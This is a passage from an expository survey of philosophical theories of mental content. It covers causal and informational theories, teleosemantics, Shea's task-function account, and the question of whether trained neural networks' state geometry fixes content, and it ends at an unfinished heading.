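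Retinal images pose another difficulty. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs cause S only by producing one particular kind of image on the retina. If that kind of image stopped causing S, dogs would stop causing it too. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop causing S, while the old kind of image would still cause it. The link between dogs and S therefore depends on the link between the image and S, and not the other way round, so Fodor's conditions imply that S means the image rather than dogs.

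Dogs produce many different images and sounds. Breaking the link between any one of these and S leaves the other links in place, so there is no single link on which all the rest depend. S would then have no content under Fodor's conditions. Ryder reports Fodor's reply that the list of sensory patterns is open-ended. Almost anything can make someone think that a tuba is nearby, including a report in any language they understand. Fodor held that tubas can figure in a law but an open-ended list cannot. This is a reasonable defence for beliefs, which draw on everything a person knows. It doesn't work for simple perceptual states that respond to a fixed set of patterns, and Ryder suggests that a defender of Fodor might accept that those states are about the patterns.

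The theory also has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart. People once couldn't distinguish the minerals jadeite and nephrite, and thought of both as jade. If jadeite had stopped causing their "jade" state, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa. Because each link depends on the other, the theory implies that the state means neither "jadeite" nor "nephrite". Nor can it mean "jade", because breaking the link with either mineral would also break the link with jade.

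The most serious objection is that such dependences are hard to explain without appealing to meaning. A pattern of neural activity is a chemical event, and there is no obvious physical reason why foxes can produce it only because dogs can. The natural explanation is that the pattern means "dog" and that people mistake foxes for dogs. But Fodor can't use this explanation, because he needs the dependence to explain the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the theory may be misguided unless someone finds a better explanation.

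### The distality problem

The trouble with retinal images is an instance of a general difficulty called the distality problem. Ryder explains it with a car's fuel gauge, which represents the level of fuel in the tank. The needle's position depends on the fuel, but it also depends on the current in the wire that leads to the gauge. Unlike dogs and foxes, which are alternative causes, the fuel and the current are both present on every normal occasion, because the fuel affects the needle through the current. A theory of content has to explain why the needle represents the fuel rather than the current.

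Probabilistic theories tend to misidentify what a unit represents. Suppose that the dog unit fires if and only if a certain kind of image falls on a camera's sensor, and that 90% of dogs and 40% of foxes in the original scenes produce such an image. Because the unit always fires when the image is present, the image scores log₂(1 / 0.2), or 2.32 bits, compared with 2.17 bits for "dog". The rule that avoided the disjunction therefore implies that the unit represents the image on the sensor rather than the dog.

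Roche and Sober prove that no choice of numbers can avoid this result. Let X be the distant object, N the nearer cause and B the event of the state's occurring. If X affects B only through N, then:

P(B | X) = P(N | X) × P(B | N) + (1 − P(N | X)) × P(B | not N)

P(B | X) is thus an average of P(B | N) and a smaller probability. Unless X produces N every time, this average is lower than P(B | N), so the nearer cause has the higher score.

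They also checked whether another purely probabilistic rule could solve both problems. Their test was lenient, since a rule passes if it gives the right content for even one set of probabilities, realistic or not. The table shows the results for seven basic rules.

| A state means X if and only if ... | Can it avoid the disjunction? | Can it avoid the nearer cause? |
|---|---|---|
| X is certain given the state | No | No |
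| the state is certain given X | Yes | No |
| the state makes X more probable | Yes | No |
| X is more probable given the state than any other candidate | No | Yes |
| the state is more probable given X than given any other candidate | Yes | No |
| the state adds more to the probability of X than to that of any other candidate | Yes | No |
| X adds more to the probability of the state than any other candidate does | Yes | No |

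None of the basic rules passes both tests, and neither does any of the 240 rules that Roche and Sober built by joining them with "and" or "or". Correlation, as statisticians define it, fails the distality test, and so does the two-step rule based on average mutual information.

Among the basic rules, only the one that chooses the most probable candidate given the state can avoid choosing the nearer cause. It can do so when the state sometimes occurs without that cause. In Roche and Sober's example, the probability given the state is about 0.68 for the distant object and about 0.63 for the nearer cause. But a disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its parts, so the rule cannot favor "dog" over "dog or fox".

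Roche and Sober found one unusual measure that passes both tests. It squares the probability of X given the state and subtracts the square of the probability of X beforehand. But they see no good reason to square the numbers, and the measure fails once they add the natural assumption that both dogs and foxes make the state more likely. In the original dog and fox scenes, it gives 0.77 for "dog" and 0.94 for "dog or fox". They still think it is too early to abandon the approach, since they examined a small range of the possible rules. But the result is strong evidence against the theories philosophers have actually proposed, because the tests were so easy to pass.

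One solution is to add a condition that isn't about probabilities. Peter Schulte argued in 2018 that a perceptual state is about a distant object only if a constancy mechanism produces it. Such mechanisms compensate for changes in the sensory signal, for example so that an object doesn't seem to shrink as it moves away. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* applies the proposal to someone who sees a snake. Their perceptual state might be about the snake or about the snake-shaped impression on the retina. The paper argues that the core of Schulte's solution is a restricted version of one Dretske offered in 1986, and that Schulte doesn't argue for the restriction. It also argues that a further condition, which Schulte introduced to deal with a disjunction problem, is ad hoc.

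### Things that cannot act as causes

Most causal theories can allow for thoughts about dogs when none are nearby, because they base a state's content on what generally causes it, not on what causes it each time. They have more trouble with thoughts about numbers and logical relations. Addition, for example, is not an object or event, so it can't cause anyone to think of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists usually reply that they are offering only sufficient conditions for content, so states that don't meet the conditions may get their content in other ways, such as from their role in reasoning. This reply is consistent, but it means that a causal theory cannot be a complete theory of content.

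Unicorns don't exist, so they can't cause thoughts about unicorns. Theorists who rely on laws can say that unicorns would cause such thoughts if they existed, and that this law holds even though there are none. Or they can treat the thought as a combination of simpler ones, about horses and horns, that do have suitable causes. The appeal to laws doesn't work for Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers mistakenly believed orbited inside Mercury's path, because laws relate properties and Vulcan was supposed to be a particular object. A combination of simpler thoughts might still work, since the astronomers could describe where the planet was supposed to be.

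Some states may misrepresent the world in the same way every time. Angela Mendelovici gives the example of a state that represents objects as intrinsically heavy. Nothing is intrinsically heavy, because an object's weight depends on where it is, but the same objects on Earth would always cause the state. Someone with such a state might wrongly expect an object to be as hard to lift on the Moon as on Earth. To explain the mistake, a theory has to allow the state to represent a property that never causes it. Mendelovici argues only that a theory of content should allow for such states, not that people have them.

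Robert Cummins raised a different difficulty in 1997. People often recognise a dog from what they know about dogs, such as that they have fur, tails and four legs. If they need this knowledge before dogs can cause the "dog" state, they must already have other states with content. A causal theory may therefore explain how someone acquires a new representation, but it cannot use such knowledge to explain how they acquired their first ones.

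### Artiga and Sebastián's critique

Marc Artiga and Miguel Ángel Sebastián argued in 2020 that the newer informational theories, including those of Usher, Eliasmith and Rupert, have four serious problems. They accept that these theories allow for some errors, which Dretske's original definition did not, but argue that the theories rule out a common kind. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, so predators avoid both. Suppose that droneflies set off a predator's warning state slightly more reliably than bees do. On the newer theories, the state cannot then represent bees. But the predator is passing up harmless food, which makes sense only if the state represents bees, or at least something dangerous. A supporter could accept that the state represents droneflies, but would then have to give up the ordinary explanation of why the predator stays away.

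Artiga and Sebastián's objection about distality concerns a brain region that responds to faces. Activity there depends at least as strongly on activity earlier in the visual system as it does on faces, so the theories seem to imply that the region represents other parts of the brain. Roche and Sober agree with the conclusion and prove the claim about dependence, which they point out Artiga and Sebastián assert without argument.

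The third objection is that the theories match states to contents too strictly. Two surfaces that reflect light differently can look exactly the same colour to people. If one of them sets off a visual state slightly more reliably than the other, the theories imply that the state represents only that surface. A stricter version, based on Usher's work, also requires that no other state make the represented thing more probable. Under this version, a visual state and an auditory state could not both represent the path of the same moving object unless they made that path equally probable.

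Finally, Artiga and Sebastián distinguish the question of why a state means one thing rather than another from the question of why it means anything at all. They argue that information cannot answer the second, because almost everything carries information about its causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this is a separate problem. If a theory gives sufficient conditions for a state to mean "dog", then meeting them explains why the state means something. That is correct, but it commits the theory to saying that everything that meets its conditions has meaning. Tree rings, for example, depend more closely on the tree's annual growth than on most other things, but few people would conclude that a tree has states that can be true or false.

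Artiga and Sebastián suggest supplementing information with functions, and Heemskerk develops a theory of this kind in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (2024). Heemskerk argues that many neuroscientists already assume it when they study how people recognise faces and other objects. On this theory, the function of a neural system first limits the possible contents of its state to those that could explain the ability in question. In a simple example involving faces, the candidates are the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears and the width of the mouth. The state then represents whichever candidate shares the most mutual information with it.

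## Functions and use added to the causal link, from 1984

Heemskerk's theory is a recent version of teleosemantics, which many naturalist philosophers have adopted since the 1980s. Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use the state. In the informational version, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function.

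A mercury thermometer shows why functions might help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the height of the mercury depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so the same tube could serve as a pressure gauge. Its function determines which of the two it measures. But people give thermometers their functions, so their content is derived. A theory of underived content needs functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions.

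### Functions from natural selection

A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so only the pumping explains why animals have hearts today. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's function, in the sense called a selected-effect function, and the sound is a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes Karen Neander's influential 1991 definition. In simplified form, a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of its type did that made the organism's ancestors fitter and so led natural selection to favour the genes for the trait.

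A trait can have a function it can't perform. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete the hormone melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Functions can also change. The wings of a penguin's ancestors had the function of flight, but its flippers no longer do, so some theorists hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function.

The encyclopedia's entry on causal theories describes rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog is present and make the rabbit freeze. Dogs are less likely to notice these rabbits, so they leave more offspring, and the neurons spread through the population. The neurons now have the function of registering dogs. If a goat sets them off, they fail to do what natural selection preserved them for, so they misrepresent the goat as a dog.

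On this view, a state can be wrong most of the time, just as most sperm never fertilise an egg although that is their function. Shea notes that an alarm can be worth having even if it correlates only very weakly with predators, because a missed predator may be fatal. Functions also help answer Artiga and Sebastián's objection about droneflies. Even if droneflies set off a predator's warning state more reliably than bees do, only bees sting, so the state was useful because it kept predators away from bees.

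### What the frog's signal represents

A frog snaps its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving. Most such things near a pond are insects, but a frog will also snap at a black pellet. Theorists who hold that functions determine content disagree about whether the visual state that triggers the snap misrepresents the pellet.

Ruth Millikan, who published her theory in 1984, holds that a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, a system that responds to it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers are the consumers, and they dive for cover. The slap means danger because diving helped earlier beavers survive when there was danger and otherwise wasted their energy. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the consumer. That mechanism exists today because it fed earlier frogs when the signal coincided with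 food. So the signal means that frog food is present, and it misrepresents the pellet.

This also lets Millikan answer the distality problem. Only the food, not its image on the retina, can feed the frog, so the signal represents the food.

Neander's theory, which she developed in 2013 and 2017, bases a signal's content on what the system producing it has the function of responding to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never responded to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured it for doing so. On this theory, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present, and it represents the pellet correctly. Errors are still possible, since a frog with damage to the thalamus, a relay area in the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

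Neander argues that visual states represent objects rather than retinal images because the visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round. Her full theory also requires a second-order similarity, so it does not rely on causes alone.

Each theory has awkward consequences. An infected fly doesn't nourish a frog, and neither does a fly that lures it within reach of a crow. Neander argued that, on Millikan's theory, the frog's signal would therefore have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the signal could have such a specific content only if the visual system picked up information about infections and crows, which it doesn't. The reply is reasonable, but it gives the producer a larger role than her early statements of the theory suggest.

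Paul Pietroski raised a different objection in 1992 with a story about imaginary animals called kimus. A mutation gives some kimus a brain state that red things cause and that the kimus enjoy. Every morning these kimus climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, and so avoid the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only for this reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorfs this way, although kimus may be unable to recognise a snorf. Pietroski observed that if someone planted a red flag among the snorfs, the kimus would join them. Millikan accepts that the state has this meaning and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. On Neander's theory, the state represents red.

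The contents Neander assigns suit research on vision, because standard theories hold that the brain represents the surface features of objects before it represents anything deeper. The contents Millikan assigns explain why snapping keeps frogs alive, and why a frog that fills up on pellets starves. One description may not have to serve both purposes.

David Papineau, who also published a functional theory in 1984, starts with desires. A desire is for whatever effect natural selection or learning favoured it for producing. A belief's content is roughly the condition under which actions based on the belief are guaranteed to satisfy the person's desires. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge because of a certain belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. The theory has to explain new desires that have no history of success, such as wanting to bury a broken phone under a magnolia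 tree. Papineau could reply that people build such desires out of concepts that acquired their content in older desires. He long doubted that frogs' states have determinate contents, since frogs may have no beliefs or desires, but in 2016 he proposed a producer–consumer account that also covers simpler animals.

### Dretske on bacteria and learning

Fred Dretske added functions to his informational theory in 1986, proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. His test case was ocean bacteria that are harmed by oxygen. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die.

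Dretske saw that whether this is a natural case of misrepresentation depends on how one describes the magnets' function. If their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they misrepresent it, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they represent that correctly, because the bar magnet has changed the direction. Selection doesn't decide between these descriptions, because the bacteria find the sediment by following the field. Adding a second detector, such as a light sensor, wouldn't help, because the state might then have the function of indicating either a certain magnetic direction or dim light.

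Dretske first answered that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing have states that determinately represent distant conditions. For such a creature, no fixed list of nearer signals exists that the state could represent instead. Critics dispute whether this solves the distality problem. His answer also seems to imply that the senses an animal is born with can't misrepresent anything.

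In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske gave learning a different role. Suppose a light comes on whenever there is a peanut on an animal's right. The light produces an internal state in the animal, but at first this state has no effect on where the animal reaches. When the animal happens to reach right while the light is on, it gets a peanut, and the reward strengthens the connection between the state and that movement. Through learning, the state has become a detector because it indicated a peanut on the right, and on Dretske's view it now represents that a peanut is there.

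This gives content a role in explaining behaviour. The state's electrical and chemical properties make the arm move, but they don't explain why the state controls that movement rather than another. It controls that movement because it indicated peanuts when the animal was learning. However, Dretske's 1988 account of how content explains behaviour covers only this kind of learning from reward, so it doesn't extend to states whose connections to behaviour are innate.

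### Shea's theory in steps

Shea's 2018 theory extends Dretske's idea to other processes and adds structural correspondence. It does not require an identifiable consumer of the representation, which is an advantage when applying it to the brain, where signals run in loops and across levels. Its guiding idea is that correct representation should help explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails.

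The first step is to identify what the system robustly achieves. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to different inputs and under different external conditions. A squirrel that reaches a bird feeder despite wind, falls and a plastic collar does so robustly. A ball that constantly shakes itself may roll to the bottom of a crater from many starting points, but this outcome isn't robust, because the ball shakes in the same way whatever its surroundings.

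The second step is to ask why the system produces that outcome. Shea calls an outcome stabilised if producing it in the past helps explain why the system produces it now. He recognises three stabilising processes: evolution, an organism's own persistence, and learning from feedback. All three apply to a mountain chickadee that returns to food it has hidden, because finding food helped its ancestors reproduce, has kept the bird alive, and has rewarded its earlier searches. An outcome that is both robust and stabilised is a task function.

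Shea lists particular processes because a more general definition would include too much. For example, a leaking gas hose might keep leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it. The leak's past effects explain why it continues, but leaking is not the hose's task.

The third step is to look inside the system for relations to the world that help it perform the task. One such relation is correlation. An internal state correlates with a condition if:

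P(condition | state) ≠ P(condition)

To be exploitable, the correlation must also hold for the same underlying reason across the cases the system meets. If a shade of green indicates harmful bacteria on meat and also happens to indicate a toxin in leaves, someone who learned to avoid it on meat would be right about leaves only by luck.

Shea's simplest illustration is a robot that moves along a line and has to recharge. One internal quantity, r, correlates with the robot's position, and another, t, correlates with the position of the charger. The robot computes the difference:

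δ = t − r

The robot moves forward when δ is positive, moves backward when δ is negative, and stops when δ is zero. If the charger is at 8 and the robot is at 3, δ is 5, so the robot moves forward until r is also 8. If a fault makes r 2 units too high, the robot stops at 6, when r reaches 8, and gets no power because r misrepresents its position.

The quantity r also correlates with the activity of a sensor on the robot's surface, but that correlation explains the robot's success only if one adds that the sensor's activity correlates with position. The correlation between r and position explains the success directly, so r represents position. Shea calls this the unmediated explanation, and it is an answer to the distality problem. Roche and Sober's result does not rule it out, because the explanation depends on the system's task as well as on probabilities.

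Shea's theory gives the frog's state a content close to the one Millikan gives it. The state's correlation with flies directly explains how the frog gets fed, whereas its correlation with dark specks explains this only together with the fact that dark specks are usually flies. The state therefore misrepresents a pellet. Dretske's bacteria have no representations on Shea's theory. The magnetic field turns the bacterium, which swims the way it faces, and attributing content to its magnets would add nothing to that explanation.

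The other exploitable relation is structural correspondence. Shea's main example is the rat's place cells. Before a rat sets off, these cells often fire in sequences that match routes it could take. The evidence suggests that rats use the sequences to plan, and Shea simplifies by supposing that a rat compares several and takes the shortest route. This works because cells that activate one another stand for places that are close together.

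For such a correspondence to determine content, it has to meet three conditions:

1. The system's processing is sensitive to the relation among the vehicles, here the activation of one cell by another.
2. The relation in the world matters to the system's tasks, as distance does to a rat looking for food.
3. The correspondence between the two relations directly explains how the system performs a task.

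These conditions exclude the arbitrary correspondences that Newman's objection relies on, because a relation that exists only as a list of pairs would have no effect on the rat's brain.

The rat's cells represent places through both correlation and correspondence. Each cell represents a particular place because its firing correlates with the rat's being there, and when one cell activates another, this represents that the two places are close. Shea also imagines adding a cell that never responds to the rat's location but has the right connections to the other cells. He argues that it would represent a place too, as an unlabelled dot on a map does. Its position in the structure would determine which place it represented, even though it had no causal link of its own to that place.

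Other signals represent things without using structure in this way. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One could define a relation among the calls that matches how high off the ground each predator is usually found. But a monkey responds to each call without comparing it with the others, so the correspondence plays no part in what the calls mean.

The honeybee's dance is more contentious. A returning bee dances at an angle that matches the direction of the nectar, and it waggles for longer when the nectar is further away. Such systematic mappings are central to Millikan's theory, and she describes them as isomorphisms or homomorphisms. They can be minimal, though, and the beavers' slaps have one simply because the time and place of a slap are the time and place of the danger. Shea accepts that the bees' mapping is useful, since it lets them respond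 to angles that no bee has danced before. But a bee follows one dance at a time and doesn't work out relations between dances, so Shea thinks the dance represents by correlation, despite the obvious structural correspondence.

Shea's theory allows representation with or without structural correspondence, because the criterion is whether a relation explains success at a task. This is a good reason to reject the strong view that only structural correspondence can ground content. But it depends on accepting Shea's requirements for representation, which critics such as Michael Rescorla argue are too weak.

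### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an exact physical duplicate of himself that comes into existence by accident, in the usual version when lightning strikes a swamp. This duplicate, called Swampman, would talk like Davidson and greet his friends, but it would have no evolutionary or personal history. Its brain states would therefore have no selected-effect functions, so on standard functional theories they would have no content. Many people find this hard to believe, because no one who knew Davidson could tell the two apart.

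Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is wrong. Science has shown that there couldn't be water that isn't H₂O, though in 1700 it was natural to think there could. Having content could likewise turn out to depend on history, even if nobody would have guessed it. Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a claim about what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with thoughts doesn't refute it. Peter Schulte objects that a theory meant to reduce content to functions can't allow even that possibility.

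Functions can also be defined without history. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's states could then have content as soon as he exists. Shea rejects such definitions because almost any effect would be beneficial in some circumstances, and the obvious way to specify the relevant circumstances is to look at the past.

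Shea's own theory makes the problem smaller. He describes two accidental duplicates of monkeys. One reaches for the grapes it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. When the duplicates first come into existence, nothing makes one kind of reaching a success and the other a failure. Once the first duplicate has eaten a few grapes, its reaching has helped to keep it alive and learning has reinforced that behavior, so its internal states begin to have content. On theories that require evolutionary history, those states would have no content even after a lifetime of eating grapes.

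This account is plausible for simple abilities such as reaching, but less convincing for conscious experience, which Shea sets aside. If Swampman had a sensation of red as soon as it appeared, it would presumably seem to Swampman that something was red, and a state in which something seems to be so already has content.

### Indeterminacy and dog-look-alikes

A trait usually helps an animal through a series of effects. In one of Neander's examples, a change in antelopes' haemoglobin increases their oxygen uptake, which lets them graze on higher ground, improving their diet and so their chances of reproducing. Natural selection favoured the change for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's visual state detects dark specks, helps the frog catch them, and so helps to feed it. If the state's function includes the whole series, that function doesn't determine whether the state represents specks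 or food.

Jerry Fodor raised a separate problem about properties that always occur together. If every fly in the frog's environment were a small dark speck and every such speck were a fly, selection for catching one would be selection for catching the other. Shea replies that selection is a causal process and that such properties can have different effects, since a fly's being small and black plays no part in nourishing the frog.

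The reply is correct, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Millikan and Neander. Food explains why the frog's snapping was beneficial, and darkness and movement explain what triggered it. Both explanations are causal, so a theorist still has to say which one determines content. Shea chooses the first because he thinks content should explain success and failure. His theory still leaves open whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object". He accepts some indeterminacy in simple systems, since a frog has no use for distinctions as fine as those people make in words.

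Fodor's doubts also apply to the rabbits. Rabbits that freeze at anything that looks like a dog survive just as well as rabbits that freeze at dogs, so their neurons could as easily mean "dog-look-alike". Millikan and Neander reply that dogs eat rabbits and look-alikes don't, so only the presence of dogs explains why freezing was useful. Nicholas Agar's work supports the rejoinder that if the correct explanation determines the content, the content should be something like "predator with such-and-such features", since dogs were dangerous because they were predators.

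Shea's treatment of the frog suggests a partial answer. Frogs have other states for other kinds of prey, and giving all these states the content "food" would miss the differences between them. Likewise, if rabbits have a separate state for hawks, "predator" is too general for either state. But this doesn't settle whether the content is "dog" or "dog-like predator", so the reply excludes harmless look-alikes without establishing the exact content "dog".

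Evolution also cannot explain the function of every representation. Fodor doubted that natural selection shapes individual mental representations. If it did, people would have innate ideas of cars and skyscrapers as well as of colours and shapes. Most concepts must therefore get their functions in some other way, and learning is the obvious candidate.

### Learning in artificial systems

During training, the errors in an artificial network's outputs determine how its weights change, so it behaves as it does partly because of the consequences of its earlier outputs. This is the general argument that training gives a network's states functions, much as natural selection gives functions to biological traits, even though the network has no ancestors that reproduced.

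One objection is that selection requires a population whose members vary and reproduce at different rates, whereas training usually adjusts a single network. Justin Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it retains some things and not others, even if nothing reproduces. Dretske's and Shea's theories don't require learning to resemble natural selection. Shea's condition on persistence applies only to organisms, but his condition on learning applies to any system that has learned its behaviour from feedback. The learning condition also counts feedback on outcomes that are only close to the right one. This matters for networks, whose first outputs are usually wrong and improve in small steps.

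Millikan proposes another source for a learned state's function, the mechanism that produced the state. An infant's mechanism for learning faces has the function of tracking individuals, so the state it forms for the infant's father has the function of tracking him. As Shea points out, this works less well for general-purpose learning. A mechanism that only finds patterns in sound could learn a loon's call without having the function of tracking loons. The same training procedure can produce networks for very different tasks, so feedback on a particular task is a better source of specific functions.

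A more serious objection is that a network gets its functions from its designers. Engineers choose the training examples and decide what counts as an error. Shea allows that deliberate design can give a system functions, but he excludes such functions from his account of underived content because they depend on the designers' mental states. If training only carries out what the engineers intended, a network's content is derived from their intentions, as a doorbell's is.

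But arranging the feedback doesn't make everything learned from it derived. An experimenter decides which movements will earn a monkey juice, and a parent decides when to smile at a child who claps. The monkey and the child still learn from the feedback itself, whether or not they know what the adult intended. The same can be true of a machine. In one version of Shea's robot, t takes random values until the robot happens to recharge, and then keeps the value that led it there. Suppose that, because of a wiring mistake, t becomes fixed when the robot passes a heater instead. The robot will learn to return to the heater, and its learned function will come from what the feedback responded to, not from its engineer's intention that it find the charger.

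A defender of the objection can point out that juice is good for a monkey whatever the experimenter thinks, while an error score only changes a network's weights. Shea's theory doesn't require the feedback to be beneficial. On his account, a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain acquires a task function, although the habit doesn't help it survive or reproduce. But he regards such cases as marginal, and thinks content would be a much less important explanatory category if they were the only ones. The case for underived functions in trained networks is therefore reasonable but weaker than the case for animals. It also doesn't settle what those functions are, since feedback on labels may select for predicting labels rather than detecting dogs, and feedback on text may select only for predicting words.

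## Does the geometry of a network's states fix their content? From 1986

Training arranges a network's internal activation patterns so that some lie close together in activation space and others far apart. Since the late 1980s, some philosophers have argued that this arrangement gives each pattern its content.

### Hinton's family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on facts from two family trees, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same shape, with twelve people in each, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to pick out everyone who fitted, in this case Jennifer and Margaret.

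The network had one input unit for each of the 24 people and no other information about them. To name Colin, Hinton set Colin's unit to 1 and the other 23 to 0. Any two of these codes differ in exactly two places, so they are always √2 apart, and Colin's code is no closer to his sister's than to an Italian stranger's. The codes fed into a layer of six units, where training could arrange the people differently.

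The two trees contain 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them, going through the set 1,500 times, and then examined the weights leading into the six units. One unit mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Another reflected a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third reflected the branch of the family. No unit reflected sex. Hinton's explanation was that words such as "aunt" already determine the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question was of little use to the network.

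This structure helped the network with facts it hadn't been trained on. Hinton trained it twice, from different random weights, and tested it on the four remaining facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. It couldn't have done this by learning which names tend to go together, because the people in the test questions had appeared during training only with other answers.

So a network can acquire structure that its input codes lack. That structure was implicit in the 100 facts, however, and it isn't obvious that the "generation" unit is about generations. Hinton avoided the question by pointing out that one can list the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying its activity means that a person is old. The trees also illustrate Newman's objection to pure structure. Most of the units ignored nationality, so Colin's pattern was very similar to his Italian counterpart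 Alfonso's. Apart from the nationality unit, only connections to input and output units that Hinton had labelled tied each pattern to one person rather than the other.

### Churchland's proposal and Fodor and Lepore's objection

The philosopher Paul Churchland based a theory of content on the arrangement of a network's states. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) describes how the theory developed. In some of Churchland's early examples, each unit stands for a property, and a pattern's content depends on its coordinates, which are its positions along each axis. A colour, for instance, is a point in a space whose axes stand for different ranges of wavelength.

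Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 and 1996 that if content depends on coordinates, different networks can't share it. Two people can have the same thought even though their brains have different connections and patterns of activity. But a point in a space with 80 axes can't have the same coordinates as a point in a space with 100, so networks with different numbers of units could never represent the same thing. Even if two networks had the same number of units, a theorist would have to know which property each axis stood for before comparing the points, and that is already a question about content.

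In 1998 Churchland revised the theory so that a pattern's content depends on its position relative to the network's other patterns. One of his main examples was Garrison Cottrell's face-recognition network, developed using photographs of eleven people and some scenes without faces. Its activation space has separate regions for faces and other scenes. The face region divides into male and female parts, which contain smaller regions for individuals. Averaging the patterns in a region gives its prototype, and a pattern midway between the male and female prototypes corresponds to a face of ambiguous gender.

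Lines between the prototypes form a solid figure, usually with many dimensions. On the revised theory, two networks represent a domain in the same way if their figures have the same shape, even if the figures differ in position or rotation. Churchland imagined two networks that sort faces into four families. He argued that there would generally be only one way to fit one network's figure onto the other's, so a theorist could match the families across the networks without a common reference point.

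### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Aarre Laakso and Cottrell turned this idea into a measurement, which Churchland reported in 1998 and they published in 2000. They give two networks the same inputs, compute the distance between every pair of hidden patterns within each network, and calculate how well the two lists of distances correlate. The networks can have different numbers of units, because the distance between two patterns is a single number however many units a network has.

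Suppose a network with two hidden units has the patterns (0.10, 0.10) for red, (0.35, 0.10) for orange and (0.35, 0.70) for blue. A network with three hidden units has (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) for red, (0.8, 0.3, 0.3) for orange and (0.2, 0.1, 0.6) for blue. The coordinates can't match, but the distances can:

| Pair | Two-unit network | Three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| orange–blue | 0.60 | 0.70 |
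| red–blue | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Let d and e be the distances in the two networks, and d̄ and ē their averages. The correlation is:

r = Σ(d − d̄)(e − ē) / √(Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(e − ē)²)

r ≈ 0.1240 / √(0.0950 × 0.1665) ≈ 0.99

A correlation of 1 would mean the lists match perfectly except for scale and a constant difference. Swapping the labels "orange" and "blue" in the three-unit network would lower the correlation to −0.80, so the method can detect that mistake. But after swapping "red" and "orange", the correlation would still be 0.92. As with Colorado and Wyoming, the pattern of similarities does little to distinguish things that are nearly alike.

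Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort colours into five categories from reflectance spectra, which record how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. They coded the spectra in four ways, using between 3 and 96 input units. They then compared the distances between hidden states across networks. Among networks with three hidden units and the same input coding, these distances correlated above 0.9. Correlations between networks with different codings were also significant, except when one network used the "sequential" coding, whose values were assigned to the spectra rather than derived from them. The hidden distances correlated with the input distances at only about 0.2, so the networks had not merely copied the arrangement of their inputs.

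A second set of experiments varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using two of the codings. Networks with at least three hidden units, the minimum for good performance, correlated at about 0.9. Ten networks with five hidden units but different starting weights correlated at 0.93 when they used the same coding. Townsend repeated these experiments with similar results.

Networks with different numbers of units can have the same structure, and researchers can measure how closely the structures match, which answers the objection about dimensions. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the categories Churchland's theory relies on are arranged similarly. Townsend trained networks with 5 to 25 hidden units to recognise people in two sets of photographs. Comparing all the patterns gave average correlations of 0.83 and 0.74, but comparing only the prototypes gave 0.07 for both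 sets. Every network probably grouped each person's photographs together, which was enough for a high overall correlation, but arranged the groups differently. All of the networks were at least 91% accurate on new photographs, so accurate recognition didn't require similar arrangements of prototypes.

Neuroscientists use a descendant of this method, called representational similarity analysis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) explains that a researcher makes a table for each of two systems, showing the similarities between every pair of items, and then correlates the tables, often by rank. The systems can be of different kinds. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues that used 92 pictures of objects to compare magnetic signals from human brains with brain scans and with recordings from single neurons in macaques. The similarities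 among the magnetic signals matched those in early visual cortex about 101 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and those in a later area that responds to whole objects at about 132 milliseconds.

The comparison is possible because the table "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons", as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* puts it. This is also a limitation. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that studies comparing primate vision with deep networks may have produced contradictory results because researchers drew incorrect conclusions about mechanisms from similar tables. There are now many competing measures, and according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, researchers still don't agree on what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

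### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

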